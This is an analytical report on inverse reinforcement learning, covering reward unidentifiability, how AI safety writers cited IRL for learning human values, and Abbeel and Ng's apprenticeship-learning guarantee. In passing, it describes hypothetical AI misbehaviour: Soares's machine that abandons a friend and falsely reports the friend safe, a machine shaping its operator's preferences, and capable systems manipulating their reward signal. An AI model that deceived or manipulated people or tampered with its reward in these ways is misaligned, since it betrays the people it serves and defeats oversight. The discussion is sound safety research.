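# Inverse reinforcement learning in robots and driving as evidence that machines could learn human values

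## Inferring goals from behaviour, and what a success can show

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program observes an agent's behaviour and infers the goal behind it. The agent may be a person, an animal or another program. Between 2004 and 2010, researchers credited IRL and closely related methods with helicopter aerobatics, off-road navigation and the prediction of taxi routes. Writers on AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, later cited some of this work when they proposed that machines should learn human values by watching people. How far these results support that proposal depends on what a program has inferred when it reproduces or predicts someone's behaviour.

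### States, actions, policies and rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning builds on reinforcement learning, which studies agents that act step by step. At each step the agent is in some state, meaning everything about its situation that affects what happens next. For a car this might be position, speed and the surrounding traffic. The agent takes an action, such as braking, which leads to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action, and the agent tries to maximize the total. A cost is a negative reward.

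Rewards that come later usually count for less. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, use the standard formula for the total, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a discount factor of at least 0 and less than 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 3.5 to the total. If γ is 0, only the present reward counts. The value of a state is the discounted total that the agent can expect from there onwards, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on value. Computer scientists call the combination of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, rewards and discount factor a Markov decision process. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

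### The inverse problem

Ordinarily a programmer writes the reward function and the computer searches for a good policy. Writing the reward function can be the hard part. Parr (2024), in the lecture *Learning From Observing Behavior*, asks what a person is optimising when riding a bicycle. Few of the many people who can demonstrate riding could specify the answer. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point to driving, where it is difficult to write down exactly how to weigh a driver's various aims against one another. Alexander (2018) remarks in *Learning from humans* that a programmer would have to decide exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs.

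In 1998 the computer scientist Stuart Russell reversed the problem by asking which reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time and in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what it senses, and a model of its physical environment. Cao and colleagues trace the question to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer of optimal control could work out the cost function behind it, and to economists of the 1970s who tried to derive utility functions from observed choices.

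*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the first algorithms. In the simplest case, the observer knows the environment completely, knows the agent's whole policy, and assumes that the policy is optimal. The reward is unknown and depends only on the state. To test a candidate reward, the observer calculates the value of every state for an agent that follows the observed policy. The candidate passes if, in every state, no other action leads, on average, to more valuable states than the observed action does. Each of these comparisons is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, so a computer can search the passing candidates efficiently with linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best point under linear constraints. The other two algorithms extend the idea to very large state spaces, where the reward becomes a weighted sum of measurable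 features, and to the more realistic case where the observer has only a limited set of recorded trajectories.

Far too many candidate rewards pass this test. A reward of zero everywhere passes whatever the agent does, because every action then leads to equally valuable states. Ng and Russell call this degeneracy and treat it as the key issue in all three algorithms. As Alexander explains, they break ties by preferring rewards under which the observed action beats the next best by a wide margin, and by preferring small rewards, with most states at zero. These rules select a reward, but the agent's behaviour does not show whether its own reward has the properties they favour.

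### Why behaviour leaves the reward undetermined

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate three sources of the ambiguity. A constant reward makes every behaviour optimal. Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change which behaviour is best. And the observed behaviour may be optimal under two substantively different rewards. An observer can exclude the constant reward by assumption and accept the rescaling, but two substantively different rewards that both fit the behaviour are a more serious problem.

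A driver can cross a river by a bridge, which takes 10 minutes and has a view, or by a tunnel, which takes 15 minutes and has none. She takes the bridge. Reward A subtracts one point per minute. Reward B does the same but adds 12 points for the view. Both explain her choice. Then roadworks begin, and the bridge takes 20 minutes.

| | Bridge | Tunnel | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A, bridge takes 10 minutes | −10 | −15 | Bridge |
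| Reward B, bridge takes 10 minutes | +2 | −15 | Bridge |
| Reward A, bridge takes 20 minutes | −20 | −15 | Tunnel |
| Reward B, bridge takes 20 minutes | −8 | −15 | Bridge |

A car that had learned reward A would now take her through the tunnel, which would be wrong if her reward is B. Watching her for another thousand ordinary mornings would not have helped, because the bridge is the best route under both rewards on all of them.

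Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this for an agent that favours better actions without always taking the best one. Whatever values an observer assigns to the states, exactly one reward function fits both those values and the agent's policy, so even perfect knowledge of the policy doesn't identify the reward function. Counting the unknowns makes this plausible. With 100 states and 4 actions in each, the reward function consists of 400 numbers. The policy supplies only 300 independent ones, because the probabilities of the four actions in each state must add up to 1. That leaves 100 numbers free, one for each state. They attribute the underlying difficulty to separating immediate rewards from future ones. For example, someone who always walks down a certain street may like the street or what lies at the end of it.

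Observing an agent under different conditions can narrow down its reward where more observations under the same conditions cannot. The same paper shows that observations of one agent, with an unchanged reward, under two different discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to an added constant. In the driver's case, the roadworks provide this variation. If she stays on the bridge when it takes 26 minutes and switches to the tunnel when the bridge takes 28, the view is worth between 11 and 13 minutes to her. To infer this, the observer must assume, rather than observe, that she reliably picks the route she likes better.

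Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless, and a fair standard of success should ignore it. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a person whose hidden reward stays the same across tasks, while each task adds its own known reward. They argue that the hidden reward should count as identified when any remaining ambiguity leaves the optimal policies the same in every task. They prove that, in their setting, this allows only for adding the same constant to the reward of every state. Rescaling the hidden reward is no longer harmless there, because the known reward fixes the scale. If minutes count as before and the view is worth 24 instead of 12, the driver will accept 12 more minutes of roadworks before she gives up the bridge.

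### When the ambiguity matters

This ambiguity does not matter for many engineering purposes. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that someone who wants only an optimal policy needs only a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. In a doctoral thesis of the same title, Skalse (2025) writes that engineers who use IRL to imitate a demonstrator do not need to infer the demonstrator's real preferences, as long as the inferred ones help with the imitation. Inferring the real preferences is crucial, however, when the aim is to understand what someone wants. Skalse has this second aim in mind, and doubts that anyone could eliminate the ambiguity entirely outside very narrow domains.

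This is in some tension with the usual case for inferring rewards. A programmer who wants a machine to do what a person did can have it copy the person's actions directly. Ng and Russell argue for inferring the reward instead because, in a line Alexander quotes, it is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also count it as an advantage that one agent can use a reward learned from another, even if their circumstances differ mildly. But when the environment changes, a wrong reward that fitted the old behaviour perfectly starts to give wrong answers. Cao and colleagues make this point by citing the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when the conditions around them change, so a model of their old decisions cannot be relied on under new conditions.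 To forecast what people will do then, an observer needs to know the specific rewards they face, not just rewards that fit their past behaviour.

### Narrow and ambitious value learning

Value learning is the proposal that an AI system learn what people value, so that programmers do not have to write it in by hand. In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* (2015), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described two ends of a range of such projects. A narrow value learner learns what a person wants in the task at hand, such as an appointment on Tuesday, preferably without inconveniencing anyone, or a fix for a particular bug that doesn't introduce new ones. It may correct mistakes that she would recognise as mistakes, but it does not pursue short-term goals very different from hers. An ambitious value learner learns her preferences over very long-term outcomes, well enough that it could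 continue to pursue her goals if she died tomorrow.

Christiano finds the ambitious project appealing in theory but very hard. People give inconsistent answers even to simple questions about how to balance their own welfare against that of others, and he thinks it unlikely that there is always a unified "what I want". The narrow project seems tractable to him, but a sufficiently clever machine will make plans that no human would have thought of, and knowing people's everyday subgoals may not be enough to judge those plans. He replies that some subgoals would still be useful guides for such a machine. For instance, people want to stay in effective control of the AI systems they use, and a machine that learned this robustly could use all its ability to keep them in control. People also have preferences about how to think a question through, which a machine could help them satisfy without knowing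 what they will conclude. And people with capable assistants may form and carry out very sophisticated plans of their own. He adds that the relationship between narrow value learning and the control of superintelligent systems is not yet well understood.

Rohin Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) defines the ambitious end more technically, as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour and then maximising it. The utility function, a close relative of a reward function, captures what humans care about. The aim is to exceed human performance. Shah observes that much work on IRL aims instead to imitate humans, which can at best equal their performance. In the discussion under the essay, he wrote that he would argue that ambitious value learning is difficult and probably not the right thing to aim for.

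### Four claims that a demonstration may support

When a robot repeats what a person showed it, people can draw stronger or weaker conclusions from its success. This report divides the possible claims into matching, prediction, reward recovery and transfer. The division is meant to help the reader and is not an established classification.

Suppose a program watches the driver cross her bridge each morning and then takes over the car. Matching is the claim that the program drives about as well as she does, which researchers can check by scoring both on the same trips. A program can pass this test without having found her reward function. For example, Abbeel and Ng say their 2004 algorithm performs close to the expert's level even though it may never recover the expert's reward. Prediction is the claim that the program can forecast what she will do, which researchers can test on trips it has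 not seen. A program might accurately predict her wrong turns without driving as well as she does, or it might drive as well as she does by a route she would never choose.

Reward recovery is the claim that the inferred reward is the driver's own, up to differences that never change the best behaviour. This is the hardest of the four claims to check, because nobody has a separate copy of a person's reward to compare with the inferred one. Researchers can make that comparison in simulation, where they write the artificial demonstrator's reward themselves, but with people they have to rely on indirect evidence. Transfer is the claim that the inferred reward still produces the wanted behaviour in situations unlike the demonstrations, such as the morning when the bridge takes 20 minutes.

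If a program has recovered the reward, it should also succeed in a new environment, provided that it knows how that environment works and can plan in it. The reverse inference, from success in a new environment to a recovered reward, is much weaker. If the roadworks had lengthened the crossing only to 13 minutes, the bridge would still have been the best choice under both reward A and reward B, and a car with either one would have passed. A new situation tests the inferred reward only if rival rewards would lead to different choices in it.

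Value learning needs reward recovery and transfer because its purpose is to have machines act well where nobody has shown them how. This is true even of narrow value learning. An assistant that has learned to make bookings for Tuesdays will match its user's habits until a Tuesday booking would inconvenience a colleague. Whether it then acts well depends on whether it learned the habit or the wish behind it. A narrow learner can at least keep to familiar kinds of task and ask when it is unsure. An ambitious one is supposed to improve on what people do, over outcomes beyond anything they have demonstrated, so it has no human performance to match and, for a long time, no human choices to check its predictions against.

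## What safety writers said the demonstrations showed

The AI safety researchers who proposed IRL as a way to learn human values seldom cited robots as evidence. Between 2014 and 2016 they relied mostly on general arguments and on the algorithms that had appeared since 1998. One research agenda counted the helicopter as a success but warned that the method might not scale safely.

### The proposals of 2014 and 2015

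In November 2014 the computer scientist Jaron Lanier complained in *The Myth Of AI* that the mythology around AI adds "a layer of religious thinking" to a technical field. Stuart Russell, who had posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 1998, replied with a short essay, *Of Myths and Moonshine*, in which he did not mention IRL. He worried that the utility function designers give a machine may not match human values, which are very difficult to pin down. If the function leaves out something people care about, a machine that optimises it will often push that thing to an extreme. Russell wanted the field to build intelligence "provably aligned with human values". He saw cause for optimism if researchers treated this as an intrinsic part of AI, much as fusion researchers treat containment.

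Edge, the online magazine that carried this exchange, also published an essay that does name a method. The essayist calls IRL "one possibility" and imagines a domestic robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning and learns that coffee is desirable in some circumstances. The problem is not expected to be easy in practice, the essay says, because people are "inconsistent, irrational, and weak-willed" and their values vary from place to place. The essayist adds that nobody yet understands how much more harm a small error in learned values would cause in a more capable machine.

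The same essay gives five reasons for optimism, and none of them is a result from robotics. There is a great deal of data on what people do and what they think of each other's actions. Machines can share what they learn. Companies have an economic incentive to solve the problem. Learning values does not seem intrinsically harder than learning how the rest of the world works. A cautious machine that started with very broad assumptions about human values would talk to people at length before it did anything serious. The fourth reason is the boldest, and it is open to doubt. Better predictions usually help a scientist choose between theories, but two different reward functions can fit everything a person does equally well, as they did for the driver who crossed by the bridge every ordinary morning.

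In *The Value Learning Problem*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, Soares (2015) thinks that specifying human values by hand is "difficult if not impossible". He considers a "do what I mean" machine, which would build a model of its operator and extract her preferences from it. He regards IRL as one such approach, citing only Ng and Russell (2000), but objects that existing versions "do not capture the full problem".

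Soares gives the example of an operator whose friend must go into hiding. The machine can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous and spend the savings on improving the operator's life. Either way, it reports that the friend is safe. If the operator trusts the report, she will prefer what she observes after the betrayal, although she would be appalled to learn the truth. A machine that judged outcomes only by what she observes would therefore get her preferences wrong. He also worries that a machine could influence its operator so that her preferences became easier to satisfy. Forbidding all influence would not solve this, because even a question affects the person who answers it. He still thinks further work on IRL may be a good start.

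Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) devote one sentence to IRL in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the best-known text of the period, which sets out the research agenda behind an open letter that had collected more than 8,000 signatures. They write that IRL "may offer a viable approach" and take the observed agent to be a "rational or nearly rational actor", citing Russell's 1998 paper and the algorithms published in 2000.

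They argue for looking at IRL because the alternatives have weaknesses. Writing a utility function that covers an entire body of law is far beyond anyone's ability, they say, and the result would be unsatisfactory anyway, because lawmakers assume that the people who interpret a law already share certain background values. With ordinary reinforcement learning, a very capable machine may find ways to manipulate its own reward signal. They also mention methods that use other models of how people think, and methods inspired by the way humans acquire ethical values.

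### The texts of 2016

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) doesn't mention the helicopter, although Pieter Abbeel, one of its four authors, had worked on it. The paper calls IRL "certainly relevant" to giving machines the right values, but finds two flaws in a simple plan in which the robot observes people, learns the human reward function and acts on it. First, a robot that adopted its owner's reward as its own would want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot maximise the owner's reward instead. The second flaw is harder to fix. IRL assumes that the person performs the task efficiently, as if no robot were there, which rules out most of what people do when they teach.

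They illustrate the drawback with a game in which a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1 and only she knows it. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

If θ is 0.49, she likes staples slightly better, and as an efficient demonstrator she would make two, worth 1.02 to her. A robot that began with every value of θ equally likely would then conclude that θ is below 0.5, act on the average of that range, 0.25, and make 90 staples. Those would be worth 45.9 to her, for a total of 46.92. If she made one of each instead, she would give up only 0.02 in the demonstration. The robot would conclude that she valued the two equally and make 50 of each, worth 50 to her, for a total of 51. The paper shows that making one of each is her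 best choice whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly between 0.45 and 0.55.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested the idea in simulation, with 500 randomly chosen reward functions on a grid. A robot that learned by IRL did better when the simulated person chose her demonstration to teach than when she collected as much reward as she could. This supports their criticism of standard IRL, but the person was a program whose reward function the researchers had written, so the experiment doesn't show how well IRL works with real people.

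In MIRI's second research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues survey eight research areas and discuss IRL under robust human imitation. They say researchers have "successfully applied" it to autonomous helicopter control, "achieving human-level performance", and cite a 2010 paper by Abbeel, Coates and Ng. They also say that more recent work by Finn, Levine and Abbeel produced good results in robotic control tasks with complicated objectives.

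They immediately warn that IRL may not scale safely, because it relies on the "faulty assumption" that demonstrators are optimising a reward function, when people are often "irrational, ill-informed, incompetent, and immoral". They note that Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman had begun to address this problem. Steinhardt and Evans later discussed it at greater length.

Taylor and colleagues claim only that the systems matched human performance. They open the same discussion by saying that it is hard to see, even in principle, how anyone could become confident that a machine has learned "our true goals" and not a similar set that diverges in some undiscovered case. This doubt concerns whether a system recovers the right reward and whether that reward transfers to new situations, and flying a helicopter well does not remove it. The safety guarantees they have in mind are also very strong, such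 as a system making no significant mistakes at all after a certain period. They leave open whether imitation can extend to work such as designing a new type of jet engine, where the machine might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer.

Russell's slides for the talk *AI: The Story So Far* contain the most confident wording of that year. They name no demonstration, but they describe IRL in three lines, the last of which reads "Algorithms and theorems already in place: probably approximately aligned learning".

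### How often each demonstration appears

| Text | Support offered for IRL | Physical success named | Reservation about people or method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's reply to Lanier | IRL not mentioned | None | Human values are hard to pin down |
| Edge essay | General reasons for optimism | None | People are inconsistent and weak-willed |
| Soares | Algorithms of 2000 | None | Observations may not capture preferences |
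| Russell and colleagues | Papers of 1998 and 2000 | None | The observed person must be nearly rational |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Earlier algorithms, own simulation | None | Standard IRL leaves no room for teaching |
| Taylor and colleagues | Algorithms and robot results | Helicopter, later robot control tasks | People may not be optimising any reward |
| Russell's 2016 slides | "Algorithms and theorems" | None | People are irrational and inconsistent |

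Of the seven texts' passages on IRL, one names the helicopter as a success and none uses off-road navigation or taxi routes as evidence, though some cite the algorithms behind those two projects. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich's 2006 paper, whose method researchers used for off-road driving, as one way to choose among the many rewards that fit a person's behaviour. They also cite the 2008 paper by Ziebart and colleagues that contains the taxi study, and their simulated robot learns with its algorithm. Taylor and colleagues cite the same paper for turning IRL into a well-posed optimisation problem. These citations are not appeals to the demonstrations, because a researcher can use the algorithm without taking a view on how well it predicted taxi drivers.

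The count covers only seven short texts, a small sample, and leaves out three books that treat the subject at greater length: Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) and Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020). A book for general readers has more room than a research agenda to describe demonstrations such as helicopter flight, so the books may well differ from the shorter texts in this respect.

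Enthusiasm for the helicopter is common outside the safety literature. *Technical Perspective*, which introduced a helicopter paper by Coates, Abbeel and Ng to readers of *Communications of the ACM*, describes aerobatics of "superhuman quality" and calls the technology "a plausible template for progress" on other difficult robotic tasks. The commentary does not mention human values, and it cautions that comparable success elsewhere is not yet routine.

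### The modest inference

The premises of an argument that the demonstrations are evidence machines could learn human values are spread across several texts in the table, but no text sets out the full argument. Its strongest version is as follows.

1. People can pursue some goals that they cannot write down accurately enough for a machine.
2. In several difficult tasks with goals of this kind, programs obtained from human behaviour a reward function good enough to perform the task or to forecast what people would do.
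3. Human values are also too hard to write down, and human behaviour carries information about them.
4. The known alternatives have serious problems of their own.
5. When a method has worked on difficult cases and the stakes are high, it is worth finding out whether it extends to harder ones.
6. Inferring rewards from behaviour therefore deserves research as a way for machines to learn human values.

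According to the helicopter commentary, even the experimenters did not know the reward function for aerobatics, which is good support for premise 1. Premise 2 can cover several tasks only if it draws on the off-road and taxi work as well as the helicopter, and the safety writers did not combine these examples. Soares, Taylor and colleagues, and Russell and colleagues all accept that human values are too hard to write down. Most of premise 4 comes from Russell and colleagues' remarks on law and on reward signals. They also make a point close to premise 5 when they defend safety research in general by comparing it to home insurance, which is worth buying even if the house will probably not burn down.

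The argument is hard to reject because its conclusion is modest. It would hold even without premise 2, because needing a method and lacking a good one are already reasons to study a plausible candidate. Russell and colleagues recommend IRL on that basis. The demonstrations add evidence that the inference can be useful with real human data and, in the helicopter's case, with a real machine.

They also give a reason to prefer inferring goals to copying actions. *Technical Perspective* recounts that early programs that learned to fly a small plane by copying an expert's actions failed badly whenever a disturbance put the aircraft into a state they had not encountered in training. Such a program has no representation of the pilot's goal, whereas one with a model of the aircraft and a reward function can compute how to get back on course. This is an argument for having a reward function, whether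 it was inferred from demonstrations or written by an engineer.

The argument therefore depends on the word "obtained" in premise 2. If engineers chose what the reward could depend on, and adjusted it until the machine behaved as they wanted, then human behaviour supplied only part of the goal. The size of that part varies between demonstrations, and no safety text in the table examines it.

Someone could also object that learning values is a different kind of problem, not a harder case of the same one. A pilot can see whether the helicopter has completed its manoeuvre, but the operator in Soares's example cannot see whether her friend is safe, so her satisfaction is a poor guide to whether the machine did what she wanted. This objection weakens the support that the helicopter gives to value learning, but it doesn't refute the conclusion that value learning is worth researching, since research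 is how one would find out whether the difference matters. A more serious objection is that some other approach might deserve the same researchers more. MIRI's agenda is consistent with this, since it places IRL within one of its eight areas and proposes work on the other seven.

### The claim that IRL already works for values

None of the seven texts draws the stronger conclusion that researchers already know how to learn human values from behaviour. Matching and prediction cannot support that conclusion. It would need evidence of reward recovery and transfer, and reasons to think that both extend from a flight or a drive to everything people care about. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues come near it when they write that "one might imagine" IRL to be a simple solution, but they reject the idea and name nobody who held it.

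Of these writers, Russell came closest to asserting it, in his line about algorithms and theorems. The line appears on a slide headed "Value alignment", and a listener could easily have taken it to mean that the technical problem was solved. The phrase "probably approximately aligned" plays on "probably approximately correct", a standard kind of guarantee in machine learning that, with enough data, a program's error will probably be small if certain assumptions hold. In their research priorities, Russell and colleagues say that learning theory offers such guarantees mostly in "somewhat unrealistic settings", and that even there a program may need a prohibitive amount of data.

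In the context of the whole talk, Russell's line is a weaker claim than it seems. He goes straight on to cooperative IRL, in which the person has a reason to teach rather than just behave optimally. On a later slide, he describes humans as "nasty, irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed, computationally limited, and heterogeneous". Listing these difficulties would be odd if the existing theorems already dealt with them. Russell probably meant that a mathematical theory of learning from behaviour existed but had not yet been applied to human values.

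The Future of Life Institute (2017), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, hosted a version of the slides from a conference the following January, and that version does not have the line. In the 2016 slides the human simply knows the value function, while the 2017 version puts "knows" in quotation marks and has the human only "usually" acting according to it. The later wording is more cautious, though the changes may reflect either second thoughts or just a shorter talk.

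Later work on the cooperative approach also did not make the strong claim. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports progress in solving larger cooperative games, including one in which a person and a robot prepare recipes from three ingredients in a simulated kitchen. But its discussion describes the field as "still far from addressing value alignment" in the real world, with its many dimensions and continuous changes.

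Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, made learning from people central to a proposal for the whole of AI. As Rohin Shah explains in *Summary of Stuart Russell's new book, Human Compatible*, one of the book's three principles is that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about human preferences. Shah describes turning this principle into a working method as an open research problem. People are nearly always in the middle of some larger plan, so a single action may be only distantly connected to what they want, and many possible actions never occur to them. Their preferences also change over time. Someone may want one thing during an experience and another when remembering it, and a machine would have to decide which preference to serve. Shah thinks a model linking preferences to behaviour sounds extremely hard to get completely right, but he adds that it may not need to be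 completely right if a machine that remains uncertain about the reward lets people correct its mistakes.

In a column for *Quanta Magazine*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later questioned whether machines could learn ethics from demonstrations. She argues that a machine would first have to grasp humanlike concepts, and that concepts such as kindness depend heavily on context. A summary by the Santa Fe Institute, where she is a professor, gives her examples of what researchers have achieved with IRL: machines that learned to play video games by observing humans, and machines that learned to do backflips from human feedback. Neither example comes from the helicopter, off-road or taxi work. The summary describes the method's supporters as hoping, not claiming, that it will bring AI closer to human ethics.

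## The 2004 performance guarantee and the simulated driver

Abbeel and Ng proved in 2004 that a program can learn to perform almost as well as an expert, judged by the expert's own reward function, without being told what that function is. Researchers later applied the pair's apprenticeship learning methods to the helicopter. The central step of the proof also shows why performing almost as well as the expert does not identify the expert's reward function.

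### Feature expectations

The proof assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of measurable features, each with a value between 0 and 1. For a car, one feature might be 1 when the car is in the right lane, and another might be 1 when it has just hit something. If φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s and w is the list of weights, the reward is R(s) = w · φ(s). The engineers choose the features, so only the weights, which express how the expert trades one consideration against another, are unknown.

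Abbeel and Ng remark in a footnote that the true reward in driving is perhaps "personal happiness". Nobody knows how to write happiness as a function of the car's situation, so the reward has to be defined in terms of lanes and collisions instead.

A policy's feature expectations are the discounted totals of each feature that it collects on average:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

Because the reward is a weighted sum, the value of a policy is w · μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value whatever the weights are. The program can estimate the expert's feature expectations by averaging over the demonstrations. It also needs a model of how actions change the situation to work out the best policy for any weights it tries.

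### Why a good match does not reveal the weights

Suppose that γ is 0.9, so that no feature can total more than 10, and that the two features are time in the right lane and collisions. The expert's feature expectations are (6.0, 0.2) and the learner's are (5.5, 0.3). The distance between these two points is √(0.5² + 0.1²), or about 0.51. A standard result, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, then limits the difference between their values:

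|w · μ(learner) − w · μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(learner) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ 1 × 0.51

Here ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Abbeel and Ng require the absolute values of the expert's weights to sum to at most 1, so this length is also at most 1. The learner's value is therefore within 0.51 of the expert's for every allowed set of weights, including sets that represent opposite aims.

| Weights (right lane, collisions) | Expert's value | Learner's value | Difference |
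|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, −0.4): keep right, avoid collisions | 3.52 | 3.18 | 0.34 |
| (0.1, −0.9): mainly avoid collisions | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| (−0.5, 0.5): avoid the right lane, seek collisions | −2.90 | −2.60 | 0.30 |

The guarantee is useful because the program does not need to know which row describes the expert. For the same reason, its success is no evidence for one row over another, since the program would perform within 0.51 of the expert under all of them.

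This is why Abbeel and Ng do not promise to recover the expert's reward. Their guarantee depends only on approximately matching her feature expectations. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) also presents the result as a reason to look for a matching policy instead of trying to recover the true weights.

Matching feature expectations does not guarantee similar behaviour. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) that many different policies lead to the same feature totals. For example, a car that has one collision on every fifth trip has the same average as a car that has two on every tenth trip. A passenger might care a great deal about the difference, but a reward that is a weighted sum of these totals cannot represent it.

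Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, raise a different problem, the units in which engineers measure the features. Suppose a collision is really 20 times as bad as a moment in the right lane is good. With weights of 1 and −20, the expert's total is 6.0 − 4.0 = 2.0, while the learner's is 5.5 − 6.0 = −0.5, which is worse than nothing. Neu and Szepesvári conclude that the guarantee holds only if the engineers have scaled the features correctly, which is a little too strong. The guarantee still holds in this example, because shrinking the weights to satisfy the theorem's limit also shrinks the gap between the totals to about 0.12, well inside the promised 0.51. But the expert's total shrinks to about 0.1, so a tolerance of 0.51 no longer promises anything useful. The engineers can't tell whether a given tolerance is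 strict or lax, because that depends on weights nobody knows.

They also tested this on a small simulated grid, measuring how far each learned policy departed from the expert's. When they replaced the features with random linear combinations that could still express the true reward, the average error of one version of the 2004 algorithm rose from 0.047 to 0.070, while their own method's error stayed close to zero. The measure somewhat favours their method, which was designed to reproduce the expert's policy, whereas the older algorithm was designed to equal the expert's reward.

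### How the program finds a matching policy

The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and repeats four steps:

1. Choose weights under which the expert does better than every policy found so far, by the widest possible margin.
2. Stop if that margin is no larger than the chosen tolerance, ε.
3. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights by ordinary reinforcement learning.
4. Work out the new policy's feature expectations, add it to the list and return to step 1.

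When the loop stops, the expert scores at most ε higher than the best listed policy under any admissible weights. A person can then look through the policies and pick one. With k features, some subset of at most k + 1 policies is always enough to examine. The program can instead choose a policy at random at the start of each trip, with probabilities that bring the average feature totals as close as possible to the expert's.

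Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version, the projection method, in which the weights are the expert's feature expectations minus those of the learner's current mixture. Suppose the expert is again at (6.0, 0.2) and the learner begins by driving carefully in the left lane, at (2.0, 0.2). The difference is (4.0, 0), so the first weights reward the right lane and ignore collisions. The best policy for those weights might keep right whatever is in the way, which would put it at (6.0, 1.2). The mixture closest to the expert uses this new policy on 16 trips out of 17, which gives about (5.76, 1.14). The next weights are about (0.24, −0.94), so they penalise collisions four times as heavily as they reward the right lane.

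Each set of weights describes what the learner still gets wrong, so the weights change between the two rounds as its mistakes change, even though the expert's preferences stay the same. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019) identifies the projection method as a case of the conditional gradient method, a standard way of optimising step by step within a bounded region. Here the region contains every combination of feature expectations that some policy or mixture of policies can achieve, and the weights give the direction of the next step.

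In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Paul Christiano similarly compares the weights to a classifier trained to tell the expert's behavior from the program's, while the program is trained to fool it. He thinks "reward function" is also a reasonable name but prefers "classifier" because it is less loaded. This kind of training can go wrong if the program is unable to match the expert. Suppose a human player of a video game sometimes collects a star, and the program cannot learn how. The classifier may learn that whoever collects a star is human. A program trained to fool it will then try to collect stars and may score very few points, even though it could have scored as well as the human without them. The theorem avoids this case by assuming that the program can find the best policy for any weights.

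Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop always ends, after a number of rounds of order

k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(k / ((1 − γ)ε))

They also prove that, to succeed with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k / δ)

demonstrations. Doubling the number of features slightly more than doubles both figures, and halving the tolerance quadruples the number of demonstrations. With 15 features, a tolerance of one tenth of the largest possible total and a 95% chance of success, the second formula gives about 19,000 demonstrations. That number is sufficient but may be far more than necessary. If the expert's reward is not exactly a weighted sum of the chosen features, the possible shortfall grows with the size of the mismatch.

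For all of this to hold, the expert only has to be trying to maximise such a reward, "without necessarily succeeding". If she performs poorly, the program has a lower standard to meet.

### The grid world

The first experiment used a simulated grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions. Each region had a 10% chance of carrying a reward, and the demonstrator was a program that followed the optimal policy. An agent could try to move in any of four directions, but 30% of its moves failed and sent it somewhere at random.

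With only a few demonstrations, the learner came close to the demonstrator's performance. Abbeel and Ng compared it with three simpler programs. One copied the demonstrator's action in any square where it had seen one and moved at random elsewhere. This program needed far more demonstrations than the learner. The other two used a single rule for each region, based on how often the demonstrator had moved in each direction there, and never reached the learner's level. The learner did better because it could use a reward to choose actions in squares that the demonstrator never visited.

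The learner also had a good deal of help, because its 64 features corresponded exactly to the 64 regions from which the researchers had built the reward. This guaranteed that it could represent the true reward. It needed even fewer demonstrations when the researchers also specified which regions carried rewards. This was the only experiment in which they knew the true weights, but they didn't report whether the learner had recovered them. They reported its performance and how closely its feature expectations matched the demonstrator's.

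### The highway simulator

In the second experiment, the demonstrator was human. Abbeel and Ng built a simulated three-lane highway on which the car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. The driver has five actions: steer to one of the three lanes, or drive along the left or right verge. Since the car can't slow down, leaving the road is sometimes the only way to avoid a crash.

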